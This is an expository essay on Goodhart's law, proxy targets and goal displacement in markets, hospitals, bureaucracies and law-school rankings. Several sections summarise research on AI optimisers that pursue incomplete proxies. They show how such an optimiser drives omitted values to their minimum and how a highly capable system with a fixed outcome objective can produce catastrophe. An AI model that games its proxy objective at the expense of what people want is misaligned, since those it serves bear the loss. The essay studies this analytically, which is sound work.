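A defender of the market can reply that the critics have only noticed that people want different things. The merchant wants a profit, the customer wants a shirt, and both may be satisfied. Taken alone, Marx's circuit shows little more than this. The company that bought the hospital is a harsher case, but it is also a conflict between people, since rich patients outbid poor ones.

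Weber's account of the manufacturer who must conform or go under suggests, by contrast, that an economy can produce results that serve no one's ends. This would happen if every manufacturer preferred gentler rules but none could survive adopting them alone. However, Weber shows only that manufacturers who break the existing rules go out of business, not that they would prefer other rules.

Winner posed the more serious challenge to Hayek, whose argument treats people's purposes as their own. If a power company creates the demand it then meets, its sales are weaker evidence that it is serving anybody. A follower of Hayek could reply that we pick up nearly all our wants from other people. Winner largely agreed, and he refused to call manufactured wants false. He claimed only that they were not independent of the companies that met them, and that companies now stimulated wants more deliberately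 than ever before, though he offered no measurements of this.

So knowing where a want came from doesn't help much in judging it. It is more useful to ask whether buyers would still want the appliance after learning how the company had promoted it and what it would add to their bills. Many would, and for them the appliance serves an end they endorse, even though an advertisement gave them the idea. Where most buyers of a product would not, a firm can still grow by selling it, and Hayek's price signals will then reflect wants that the buyers themselves would disown.

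Some of Winner's other evidence supports Hayek's view. NASA is a public agency with an official mission, and Winner thought the best examples of organisations bending politics to their own needs were also public agencies, such as the US Army Corps of Engineers. Such agencies have stated goals, so a common goal evidently doesn't prevent the problem. The manufacturers that take over their suppliers are harder for Hayek to explain, because his price signals depend on a market that newcomers can enter.

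### Where the two sides could agree

Neither side needs to treat the lack of a common goal as the fault. Marx objected to what each owner of capital pursues. Winner disagreed with Ellul's forecast that the state would end up coordinating everything, and expected many large organisations to resist central control. A single national goal could easily make matters worse. A government that made GDP growth its goal would be treating the country as one big firm, which Hayek warned against, and by Weber's reasoning the GDP total would not show whose needs the growth had met.

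Both sides could accept that an economy without a common goal serves people to the extent that they have money to spend and would, on reflection, approve of what they buy. Either condition could fail even while firms' sales rose and their accounts were properly kept. Whether output could keep rising after people had stopped buying altogether is a question for economic models. The two sides would still disagree about the remedy. If the ninety households received an income, Hayek's price system could serve them again, and he would let them decide what to buy. Winner would also want to know who had shaped their choices and whether they had any say in what the producers built.

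## Why does optimising a proxy damage the purpose behind it?

As Goodhart's law implies, a proxy starts to diverge from its goal when money, jobs or survival depend on it. If nothing depended on them, a newspaper could print a hospital's waiting times for decades without changing how the doctors treat anyone. Biologists, economists and AI researchers broadly agree on why the divergence happens, but agree less on how much damage it does.

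### Cheap routes to a good figure

John and colleagues describe the mechanism in terms of a *regulator*, which has a goal, and *agents*, which it rewards or selects according to a proxy. In the town hospital example, the ministry is the regulator and the hospitals are its agents. A market can also be a regulator in this sense.

They propose that a pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to offer ways of improving the proxy without serving the goal. A hospital can shorten its waits by opening another operating theatre, which also helps patients. It can also restart patients' clocks, which improves only the figure. Some things that help patients, such as a nurse phoning them a week after surgery, don't affect the figure. The ministry rewards short waits in the hope of getting more operating theatres, but the same reward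 gives managers a reason to restart clocks and stop the nurse's calls.

The easiest ways to improve a proxy often bypass the goal behind it. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric once paid its typists by the keystroke, and some apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key over and over. John and colleagues expect such shortcuts to be more common in more complex systems, where nobody can trace every action to all its consequences, but they say this hypothesis still needs rigorous testing.

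Natural selection can favour such shortcuts too. Some marsupials give birth to more young than they have teats, and a biologist once watched 18 newborn opossums reach the pouch and compete for 13 teats. The race seems to test the newborns' health, with speed as the proxy. Marsupials are born with exceptionally strong forearms, and a weak newborn that has put its growth into its forearms can beat a healthier one that has grown evenly.

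### What holds a proxy in place

Optimising a proxy doesn't always damage the purpose behind it. Some proxies are hard to fake because they depend directly on the thing they measure. Others inflate but stay useful, as school grades do if A students are still better than B students.

The market places a further check on companies. In an example from John and colleagues, a company aims for profit, so it judges its sales department by revenue, and the department judges its salespeople by the number of calls they make. Salespeople who cut calls short to fit more in will lose sales. If managers don't correct this, the company may go bankrupt, and that risk limits how far any measure inside the company can drift from the goal of profit. Some economists infer that a pay scheme common among surviving firms must be a good one. Many biologists similarly assume that the signals animals use to judge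 each other are reliable once evolution has reached a stable state.

John and colleagues doubt that such systems settle down. Agents find a trick, the regulator raises the standard or adds another measure, and the agents find a new trick. The largest systems also have no higher level to correct them. The market punishes a company that misuses its sales figures, but profit is itself a proxy for the well-being of the people who trade. Braganza points out that it is unclear what would select among whole markets, or whole academic systems, as markets select among firms. A company with misleading figures may close within a year, but an economy in which profit has stopped reflecting how well people live is not corrected so quickly. Braganza therefore suspects that the problem matters more there than inside firms.

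### Competitors who care about the goal

Smaldino and McElreath simulated research groups that drifted into careless methods. These groups had no concern for the truth that might have held them back. Braganza simulated 100 competitors, who could represent scientists or firms, to test whether such a concern could stop the drift.

Each competitor puts in some effort, *e*, and has a way of working, which Braganza represents as a direction. One direction is best for the proxy and another is best for the goal, with an angle γ between them. A competitor working at an angle θ from the proxy's direction produces:

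- proxy value = *e* cos θ
- goal value = *e* cos (γ − θ)

Suppose that *e* is 10 and γ is 45°. Working purely for the goal produces 10 units of goal value and 7.1 of proxy value, and working purely for the proxy produces the reverse. At a γ of 90°, working purely for the proxy adds nothing to the goal, and at 120° it takes away 5 units.

In each round, the competitors choose how hard to work after seeing how the others are doing. Those whose proxy value falls below a threshold are losing, and each has about a one in ten chance of dropping out for good. A newcomer then copies how a randomly chosen winner works, with a small random change, but doesn't inherit the winner's talent. The intensity of competition is the share of competitors below the threshold.

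Braganza first ran this for 100 rounds, with γ at 45° and competitors who cared only about winning. Some competition helped the goal by making people work harder and keeping talented ones in. Both proxy and goal value peaked when about 60 per cent were losing. When 90 per cent were losing, many gave up, especially those whose methods served the goal, even if they were talented. Some of the losers contributed more to the goal than many of the winners.

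In a run of 10,000 rounds, Braganza gave the competitors a moderate concern for the goal. Their methods still drifted towards the proxy, but the drift stopped before they served only the proxy. Competitors who drifted furthest knew they were contributing little to the goal, and on average this left them too unmotivated to keep up. Fiercer competition made the drift reach the same stopping point sooner. When competitors could choose their methods as well as their effort, the drift stopped about twice as far from the pure proxy.

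So it helps if people care about the goal, and it helps more if they are free to act on it. But the simulation can't show how much damage real proxies do, because Braganza chose the angle between the proxy and the goal. At 45°, even people who work purely for the proxy do some good, and they do harm only above 90°. At such angles, caring about the goal can lower proxy scores, so a ministry that looked only at the scores might conclude that its most conscientious staff were performing badly.

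### Paying for one task out of two

Braganza took the idea of people with two motives from economics. In the classic 1991 paper on workers with several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued that pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

A hypothetical nurse has four free hours in a shift to spend on discharge paperwork, which the hospital counts, or on sitting with frightened patients, which it doesn't. The nurse would give up to £40 for the first hour with patients, £30 for the second, £20 for the third and £10 for the fourth. On a flat wage, the nurse spends all four hours with patients. If the hospital pays a bonus of £15 for each hour of paperwork, the nurse spends three hours with them. At £35 it is one hour, and at £50 it is none. The nurse cares about the patients as much as before, but each hour with them now costs the nurse a bonus. A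 nurse who cared only about money would spend all four hours on paperwork for any bonus, however small.

The hospital can't solve this by paying for both tasks, because it can't measure the second. According to Braganza's summary of this literature, researchers usually conclude that the less accurately a measure reflects the goal, the weaker the rewards attached to it should be. If the measure is useless, a fixed wage may be best. John and colleagues say this is why so many companies pay fixed wages when they could pay by results.

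The example also suggests why people often keep doing some unmeasured work under ordinary bonuses. The nurse has a reason to sit with patients, and will stop only if the bonus is large enough to outweigh it. Where nobody in the system has such a reason, a much smaller incentive is enough to displace the unmeasured work.

### A machine with one instruction

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimiser with no motive except its proxy. A person cares about several features of the world and would like more of each. A robot can change the world, but its instructions mention only some of these features. Every feature uses up limited resources, and each has a floor below which it can't fall. The model is about AI, but *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth) applies it to proxies in general, such as test scores for education or GDP for welfare.

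Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if the robot's changes settle at some final state, every feature its instructions leave out is then at its lowest possible level. Suppose one of those features, say comfort on the wards, were still above that level. The robot could reduce it slightly without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final.

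The robot cuts comfort only because comfort uses resources that could increase the proxy. A good thing that used no resources would be safe, but under the model's assumptions everything uses some.

Neth notes that the features could be the well-being of different people. Read this way, the theorem is relevant to the invented village where ten households do all the spending and ninety have no income. If producers pursue only sales, their proxy leaves out the well-being of the ninety, and anything the ninety use that could help produce more for the ten is wasted in terms of sales. Property law and charity, which the model omits, might still protect the ninety.

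Driving some features to their minimum may not make things worse overall, since the others have gained. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined the overall effect in an imaginary recommendation system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. When the proxy counts revenue and engagement quality, true value rises, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls below its starting level whichever two features the proxy includes.

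### The same proxy can help or harm

Neth gives a smaller example that is easy to check by hand. There are two good things, *x* and *y*. Neth calls them happiness and beauty, but for the hospital they could be prompt treatment and follow-up care. True value is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x* alone. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them by the rule

2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20

so each extra unit of either costs twice as much as the one before. The best state divides the resources equally. Then 2^*x* is 10, *x* and *y* are both about 3.32, and the total is about 6.64. The proxy is highest when *y* is zero. Then 2^*x* is 19, and *x* is about 4.25, which is also the total.

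Suppose the hospital starts with 3 units of each. This uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, so its managers can spend the remaining 4 on prompt treatment before they have to cut anything.

| | Prompt treatment (*x*) | Follow-up care (*y*) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Follow-up cut to 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Follow-up cut to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
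| Follow-up cut to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The proxy improves at every step, while true value rises and then falls well below where it began. Each unit of follow-up care that the managers give up also yields less prompt treatment than the one before, from 0.42 units for the first to 0.08 for the last. A minister who saw only the figures for *x* could not tell when the gains turned into losses.

Suppose instead that the hospital starts with 2 units of each, for a total of 4. Pursuing the same proxy leads to the same final state, worth 4.25, which is slightly better than where it started. It would have done much better to stop at 4 units of prompt treatment and 2 of follow-up care, for a total of 6. A target can therefore improve a neglected service and damage a good one, even if managers pursue it the same way in both.

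### When the loss is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identified a general condition under which pursuing a proxy must end badly, a mathematical property called *compactness*. It concerns the set of states that resources allow, ignoring the floors, and that are worth at least a given amount. Roughly speaking, compactness means that one can't go on forever in any direction without leaving this set, whatever amount is chosen. They proved that if and only if this condition holds, pursuing any incomplete proxy can push true value below any given level, provided that the floor of some feature the proxy omits is low enough.

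The hospital example meets the condition. Suppose *y* could fall below zero, as it might if bad aftercare injured patients. However far *y* falls, *x* can't exceed 4.32, because 2^*x* can't exceed 20. With a floor of −1 for *y*, the proxy's optimum is worth about 3.29. With a floor of −10, it is worth about −5.68, and it keeps falling without limit as the floor is lowered.

Neth raises two objections. First, the theorem doesn't imply that harm will happen with the floors we actually have. The hospital that starts at 2 and 2 satisfies compactness and still gains, because the floor at zero stops its managers from going further. Second, compactness excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, because every state is worth at least the minimum and the set is therefore unbounded. Yet a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth shows this by converting *x* +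 *y* to a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Compactness now fails, but managers who pursue the proxy still end up with no follow-up care.

Neth replaces compactness with two simpler conditions. One of them, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every best possible state has at least one feature that the proxy leaves out and that is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy pushes all of the left-out features to their minimums, so it can't lead to a best state. The hospital meets this condition because its best state includes 3.32 units of follow-up care. Optimising the proxy gives the hospital a value of 4.25 instead of the best possible 6.64, a shortfall of about 2.4. It would be worth giving up as much as that to find out what patients need and pursue it directly.

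*Actual Balance* holds if some feature that the proxy leaves out is now above its floor, and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present state. It holds for the hospital that starts at 3 and 3, which is worth 6, because no state without follow-up care is worth more than 4.25. It fails for the hospital that starts at 2 and 2. Actual Balance guarantees proxy failure in the strict sense, where pursuing the proxy leaves people worse off than doing nothing, whereas Minimal Balance guarantees only that they miss a better outcome.

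Some proxies pass both tests. Suppose that *x* + *y* can't exceed 5, true value is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Putting everything into *y* then maximises both the proxy and the true value, because each unit of *y* is worth twice as much as the unit of *x* it displaces, however much *y* there is already. It is hard to think of a public service like that. The first hundred heart operations in a district probably matter more than anything else the money could buy, but the last hundred may not.

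Actual Balance is much easier to believe. To apply it to a hospital, we name something its targets leave out, such as pain relief, and ask whether any improvement in waiting times could make up for losing all of it. For most hospitals the answer is surely no. Neth's results describe where the pursuit of a fixed proxy ends up, but not how quickly it gets there. They also leave out uncertainty, strategic behaviour and outside events. A real government may change its target or lose an election long before pain relief reaches zero, and Neth discusses stopping in time as one remedy.

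Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that optimising a proxy can help at first. If the proxy covers the features that currently bring the most value for the resources they use, and the optimiser wastes nothing, then small enough gains in the proxy also serve the purpose behind it. This fits the table, where the hospital's first step was an improvement.

### Useless, harmful or catastrophic

In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, pushing a proxy further eventually becomes useless. In the *strong* form it becomes harmful, possibly without limit. Suppose a ministry expands only its top-scoring hospital, and each hospital's score is its true quality plus an unrelated error from luck and clever booking. If quality and error both follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average hospital is real, however many hospitals there are. But if huge errors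 are much more common than huge differences in quality, the top score among thousands of hospitals will almost always be due to an error. The winner's true quality will then be about average, so choosing it achieves nothing.

That is only the weak form. In the strong form, the error has to reduce quality, as it does if the hospital pays for its clever booking out of the ward budget. John and colleagues give a reason to expect trouble in complex systems, where relationships tend to be unstable and make extreme outcomes more common.

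*Take Goodhart Seriously*, a paper on training general-purpose AI, argues that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, because anything milder requires narrow conditions, and that nobody can know in advance where the gains will turn into losses. The table supports the second claim, since the figures for *x* don't show where the turning point is. The first claim is a judgement about which conditions are likely, and it's harder to assess for a hospital or an economy than for a computer program. Whether harm can grow without limit also depends on the scale used to measure value. It can't on Neth's scale, which runs from 0 to 1, but the hospital's patients fare just as badly whichever scale is used.

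A loss can be limited in size and still take away nearly everything people value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures value on a scale from −1 to 1 and compares two robots. The first knows nothing about its surroundings or what people want, so it will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The second understands its surroundings perfectly but pursues a random objective. It will rearrange the world to suit that objective, and people would find most such arrangements worthless. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

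Marklund and colleagues argue that a capable enough system will lead to catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. To prevent this, the objective would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Their proof assumes certain conditions about the environment and people's preferences. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, and they show that limiting the system's abilities by the right amount produces valuable results.

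No ministry is anywhere near that capable. One that knows only a few ways to shorten waits may get mostly good results from its target, because the obvious ways involve treating people sooner. The theorem concerns the extreme case, but it suggests that as an organisation discovers more ways to hit a given target, the target has to cover more of what people want if it is to remain safe.

### Must there be a correct proxy?

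These models all assume a true goal and measure how far a proxy departs from it. One objection in the commentaries published with John and colleagues' 2024 article is that abstract goals have no correct proxy to compare an actual one with. Parents may disagree, for example, about what a good education is. One may want exam passes and another may want curious children. If a school gains exam passes at the expense of curiosity, only the second parent will say that its targets have failed.

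John and colleagues accept part of this. They hold that a proxy fails only relative to a particular regulator's goal. When salespeople cut their calls short to raise their call count, the proxy has failed the sales department, even though it works well for the salespeople.

We don't need a correct proxy to recognise a bad result. The officials in Hanoi could see that more rats was worse without a perfect measure of the risk of plague. Neth's conditions require little agreement about what is better. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best. Actual Balance requires an order of better and worse, but the order can have gaps and doesn't need numbers. The two parents could disagree about almost everything and still agree that a school whose pupils passed every exam and hated learning would be worse than the one they have. If they can't agree even on that, the claim that the targets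 have failed is true only from one parent's point of view.

People's values can also change, which is harder for the models to handle because they hold true value fixed. Neth cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who calls it *value capture* when simple metrics replace complex values. If teachers and parents spend twenty years looking at exam results, they may come to want little else. The gap between proxy and goal would then close without any child being better educated, and everyone would say in a survey that they were satisfied, even if they would want something else on reflection.

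## How do organisations come to serve their own rules and survival?

Robert Merton thought that officials can come to value rules for their own sake, much as teachers can come to value exam results. He explained how in a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957).

An office that handles thousands of cases needs its staff to behave predictably, so it adopts rules and drills them in following those rules. To be sure that officials will comply, the organisation encourages more devotion to the rules than the work needs. Merton compared this to an engineer making a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. The organisation also rewards that devotion through promotion by seniority, and through pay and pensions that favour long, careful service. Eventually officials become attached to the rules themselves and stop thinking of them as serving a purpose. This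 may do little harm until a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence. The naturalisation bureau held that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went on an American ship with an American expedition. It would not count the expedition's base as American soil because it had no authority over that international question.

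The bureau had a point, since a clerk who bends the residence rule for a famous pilot may also bend it for a friend. Merton noted that rules also protect junior staff from arbitrary superiors. A better sign of goal displacement would be officials who opposed changing the rule even after learning how it affected people like Balchen. Merton expected such resistance and attributed it partly to self-interest but more to pride of craft. He found the same pride even among pickpockets, who enjoyed mastering the difficult theft from a left front trouser pocket despite the risk. He did not try to measure how common goal displacement was.

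### Leaders who need their jobs

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, had earlier put more weight on self-interest. In *Political Parties* (1911), he asked why small groups of leaders controlled even socialist parties, which believed in democracy. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged.

A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't settle everything at meetings, so it hires full-time officials. They learn to negotiate and draft laws, and they control the party's newspapers and funds, which makes them hard to replace. Many of the German officials had once been manual workers, and losing office could mean going back to the workshop, so they had a strong personal reason to keep the party safe. A party with buildings and savings also has a lot to lose if the government bans it, so Michels expected its leaders to avoid the confrontations its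 programme called for.

Michels called the tendency towards rule by a few the "iron law of oligarchy", but it has exceptions. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman, describes an American printers' union in which two parties regularly replaced each other in office. Printers were well paid and proud of their trade, so a defeated leader could go back to it without losing much. Michels's mechanism seems to be strongest where leaders have no comparable job to return to.

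### Local support and its price

An organisation may also need outside allies, who can ask for something in return. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, produce cheap electricity and develop one of the poorest regions of the United States. Private power companies fought it, and many local people distrusted an agency run from Washington. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick described how the TVA won support by running its farm programme through the state agricultural colleges. The colleges had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers.

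Selznick calls this *co-optation*, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to head off a threat to it. The TVA's new allies defended it, and its farm programme came to favour the farmers they represented over tenants and black farmers. The agency also sided with these allies against other federal bodies, including one that helped poor farmers, and retreated from a policy of keeping the land around its reservoirs publicly owned. It continued to describe its methods as grass-roots democracy.

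The TVA kept its electricity programme, which many of its supporters cared about most. If it had refused the bargain and Congress had broken it up, poor farmers might have been no better off and the valley would have lost its cheap power. We can't tell from Selznick's history what would have happened, but it shows that an agency can lose part of its purpose through a series of reasonable decisions about survival, while its stated goal remains the same.

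### After the polio vaccine

An organisation can also lose its purpose by achieving it. Franklin Roosevelt, whose legs were paralysed by an illness diagnosed as polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. Its fund-raising campaign, the March of Dimes, paid for much of the work behind Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. When researchers announced in 1955 that the vaccine worked, the foundation had a national network of volunteers, but polio would soon be rare.

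The sociologist David Sills studied those volunteers in *The Volunteers* (1957). Many of them already saw the foundation as more than a campaign against one disease, and Sills expected it to find a new cause. In 1958 it turned to birth defects and arthritis, and it later concentrated on the health of mothers and babies.

The foundation outlived its purpose and then looked for another, which a strict reader of Merton could call displacement. But it did not neglect polio to stay in business. It paid for the research that made its original work unnecessary, and it announced its change of cause, so donors who cared only about polio could stop giving. Most people would endorse the new cause after thinking about it. The donors' next dollar might still have done more good at another charity, but that objection is about efficiency rather than displacement.

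The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the 1930s, lost most of its members after the federal government set up Social Security. Sheldon Messinger described in 1955 how its leaders turned to social events and selling products such as vitamins to keep it going. These activities paid for an organisation that had little else to do, whereas the polio foundation spent its money on a new problem. "Renewal" describes the foundation better than "loss", although its original goal ended.

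### Fewer ships, more officials

In *Parkinson's Law*, the historian C. Northcote Parkinson (1955) claimed that an administration will grow even if its work disappears. He argued, only half in jest, that an overworked official would rather have two subordinates than share the job with a rival, and that officials make work for each other. In his example, the subordinates soon want assistants of their own, and seven people end up amending one another's drafts of a letter that one person used to write. His best-known evidence came from the Admiralty, which ran the British Navy.

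| | 1914 | 1928 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships in commission | 62 | 20 | −68% |
| Officers and men | 146,000 | 100,000 | −32% |
| Dockyard officials and clerks | 3,249 | 4,558 | +40% |
| Admiralty officials | 2,000 | 3,569 | +78% |

The number of ships is a poor measure of the Admiralty's work, so the table can't support Parkinson's conclusion that the number of officials would have grown just as fast if the Navy had employed no sailors. Thirty years before Parkinson wrote, the minister in charge of the Navy had given Parliament thirteen reasons for the increase, listed in Hansard (1925), the official record of debates. The Admiralty had been short of staff in 1914, and its list of naval stores had since grown from about 33,000 items to 76,000. Ships now burned oil, mostly from abroad, instead of Welsh coal. A new marriage allowance and a switch from monthly to weekly payments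 of sailors' allotments had required 97 more staff.

An outside opinion is better evidence than a minister's defence of a budget. A parliamentary committee examined the department's spending and, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1928), called comparisons between the numbers of staff and sailors misleading. But the Ashburton Guardian's *British Admiralty* (1928) reports that the same committee thought the Admiralty could make substantial cuts without harming the Navy. Parkinson may therefore have been right that there were too many officials, even though his figures don't prove it.

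Parkinson was wrong that the number of officials must always rise. Hansard's *Personnel and Admiralty Staff* records a fall in headquarters staff from 3,328 in October 1925 to 3,195 two years later. (Parkinson's 1928 figure is higher, and his essay doesn't explain the difference.) Over a longer period, the number of civil servants working for the Navy, including industrial workers, fell from 186,000 in 1954 to 78,000 in 1974 (Hansard, 1974). The number of major ships fell even faster, from 321 to 90, so civil servants per ship rose from 579 to 867. These figures fit a weaker version of the law, that support staff shrink more slowly than the thing they support, but the growing complexity of ships could also explain them.

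McKee and Wintrobe (1993), in *The Decline of Organizations and the Rise of Administrators*, tested Parkinson's claim on a public education system and the steel industry, and found convincing evidence for it in both. In their explanation, managers of a shrinking organisation promote trusted front-line workers into administration to protect them from layoffs, which keeps an unwritten promise to loyal staff. This does not depend on anyone inventing work, and it happens in private firms as well as public bodies.

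*Does more school district administration lower educational productivity?* (1996) compared spending on administration with test scores in New York school districts from 1978 to 1987. The results changed with the statistical model, so they gave only weak support to the common complaint that administrators make schools perform worse.

### Do government agencies ever die?

If organisations protect themselves as well as Michels and Selznick suggest, few should ever close. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman listed 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 and found that only 27, about 15 per cent, no longer existed by 1973.

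Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's method missed many deaths. An agency created in 1930 and closed in 1950 would be missing from both of the years he compared. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be safer from closure than others. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, note that Kaufman readily admitted the bias towards continuity.

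Lewis instead followed 426 agencies that the federal government created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, 251 of them had gone (59 per cent, though the article prints 62). Glor (2013) compared death rates across many kinds of organisation, expecting private firms to have the highest average rate, but found it in the American federal government. Young agencies seem especially vulnerable. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk of closure peaks about five years after an agency's creation, and argued that politicians need time to learn how an agency performs before they close it.

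Lewis's count of terminated agencies includes some that partly survived. It covers agencies the government abolished outright and those whose name, location and functions all changed while many of their staff stayed on. When Congress closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining work. Even so, the evidence is good enough to reject the idea that agencies are nearly immortal.

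It is harder to tell whether agencies close because their purpose has gone. Lewis found that a major cause of closures was political turnover, as when a party wins power and abolishes what its opponents built. Boin and colleagues followed 63 bodies that Democrats created in Roosevelt's first term. Sixteen still existed in 2007, and Democrats themselves had closed 83 per cent of the others. The eight relief organisations lasted about 8 years on average, against 31 for the rest, as one would expect if the government closed them once the emergency had passed. But the Federal Helium Reserve, which the government set up in the 1920s to supply airships, lasted until Congress moved against it in the 1990s, although by then helium had other uses, such as in rockets.

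None of these studies measured whether the surviving agencies still did anything useful. Long survival is therefore weak evidence of goal displacement, because an agency may keep its purpose for a long time or lose it early and then close.

### Failing for decades

In *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989), Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker argued that organisations can survive despite poor results because different people want different things from them.

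Suppose a steel mill has lost money for ten years. Its owners would like to sell the land, but the workers need their wages, the suppliers need a customer, and the mayor doesn't want a thousand voters to lose their jobs. These groups had no reason to organise while the mill was profitable. As its results get worse, the owners lose interest, while the other groups have more reason to unite to keep it open. If the workers accept lower pay and the town offers a subsidy, the mill may stay open for years without ever becoming profitable.

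The mill is failing as a business, but it still serves a purpose its workers endorse. The town's residents might gladly pay a small subsidy to save a thousand jobs, but refuse if they learned that each job cost more than the wages it paid. A hospital that no longer makes patients better is a worse case, because its patients may not know it is failing. The same coalition of staff, suppliers and politicians could keep it open, and the people it was supposed to serve would bear the loss.

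### When people adopt the measure as their own

In the earlier cases, someone was usually left to object, such as a stranded pilot or a poor farmer. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) instead describes people who adopt an institution's measure as their own. Nguyen defines value capture as a process in which people with rich or still-forming values meet a simplified version of those values and let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances. For example, two friends of one of Nguyen's relatives refused to go to the opera on a long-planned European holiday because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers.

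Nguyen's main case, which draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News & World Report*. Before the ranking, some schools trained corporate lawyers and others served poor communities nearby, and applicants had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, a school that stuck to an unusual mission dropped in the ranking and lost applicants and donations, so most gave up their missions. The schools' administrators may have disliked this and had no choice. Many applicants, however, came to care about the ranking for its own sake and assumed the aim was to get into the "best" school on the list.

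Incentives explain the administrators' behaviour better than the applicants'. They explain even less about why governments became very keen to move up the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators warned that it was a gross simplification, and no concrete reward depended on it.

People can be captured by a measure without noticing. An academic may sincerely say that truth matters most, but judge each article by how often others cite it and then write more articles like the highly cited ones. Nguyen calls this *application capture*. A survey of the academic's values wouldn't reveal it, just as a hospital's charter doesn't reveal its operative goal. Using a measure is not enough for capture. Someone who counts steps for three months, asks whether they feel any healthier, and drops the tracker if they don't has not been captured.

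### If everyone endorses the measure

Even if everyone in a school system came to want only high exam scores, one can argue that no human-endorsed end would have been lost. All our values come from somewhere and change over time, and people may willingly adopt a measure because it helps them do things they would otherwise put off. Neth adds that proxies make decisions easier, so it is not clear that they are bad overall.

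Nguyen accepts much of this. He thinks that shared, rigid targets are worth having for some purposes, such as vaccination, despite their drawbacks. His objection is that we live better when we can adjust our values in response to experience, and it applies wherever a value came from and whether or not people consented to it. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He then began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home happy. An institution can't let each person redefine its measure like this, because the measure has to mean the same thing everywhere. Someone who adopts it unchanged gives up the chance to find one that suits them better.

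This gives some content to the idea of what people would want after thinking it over. Being satisfied with the scores today is not enough. But captured people may use the captured standard even when they think it over. A dean asked whether pursuing the ranking was worth it may answer by pointing to the school's rank. A fairer test would draw on something other than the measure, such as boredom, sore knees or a few months of living differently. People do sometimes abandon the captured standard. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, Nguyen spent years trying to climb the rankings in philosophy, became so bored with his own writing that he nearly quit, and then dropped the metrics to follow his curiosity.

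But captured people are not always unhappy. Nguyen says they can be energetic and wholehearted, like a businessperson who cares only about money. If such a person tries other ways of living and still prefers the old one, it is hard to argue that they have lost anything by their own standards. Their goals have changed, and a critic who still thinks they are worse off has to appeal to a view of the good life that doesn't depend on what they endorse.

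The people who accept a measure rarely include everyone it affects. Deans and applicants may all have accepted the law school ranking, but the poor communities that some schools used to serve had no say in it. Those communities can lose something they still want even when everyone inside the system is content.

The hardest case is a generation that has grown up with exam scores and has never seen another kind of education. If these people would keep the scores even after learning about and trying the alternatives, the system has lost an end that their grandparents endorsed but still serves one that living people endorse. If they would change their minds, the system has lost a human-endorsed end even though nobody is complaining. They would need at least a few schools that still teach in another way to find out which is true.

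## What happened when public institutions were run by targets?

To tell whether a target helped, researchers need a similar place without the target to compare against, and a measure that wasn't tied to rewards. They have both for English hospitals and American schools, but the evidence on Soviet factories and scientific publishing is rougher because one or both are missing.

### Waiting for an operation in England

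In 2001 the English health department began publishing ratings of zero to three stars for public hospitals, and later for ambulance services. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of target into one score, with a few key targets counting most. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this system "targets and terror", because managers whose organisations did badly faced public shaming and could lose their jobs.

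The longest wait allowed for a planned operation was 18 months in 2000. Ministers cut it in stages to six months in 2005. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* records a further cut to 18 weeks in 2008, the limit the invented town hospital has to meet.

The reported gains were large. By March 2003, English hospitals recorded almost nobody waiting more than a year. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 per cent of patients on the list, respectively, had been waiting that long. In English emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004.

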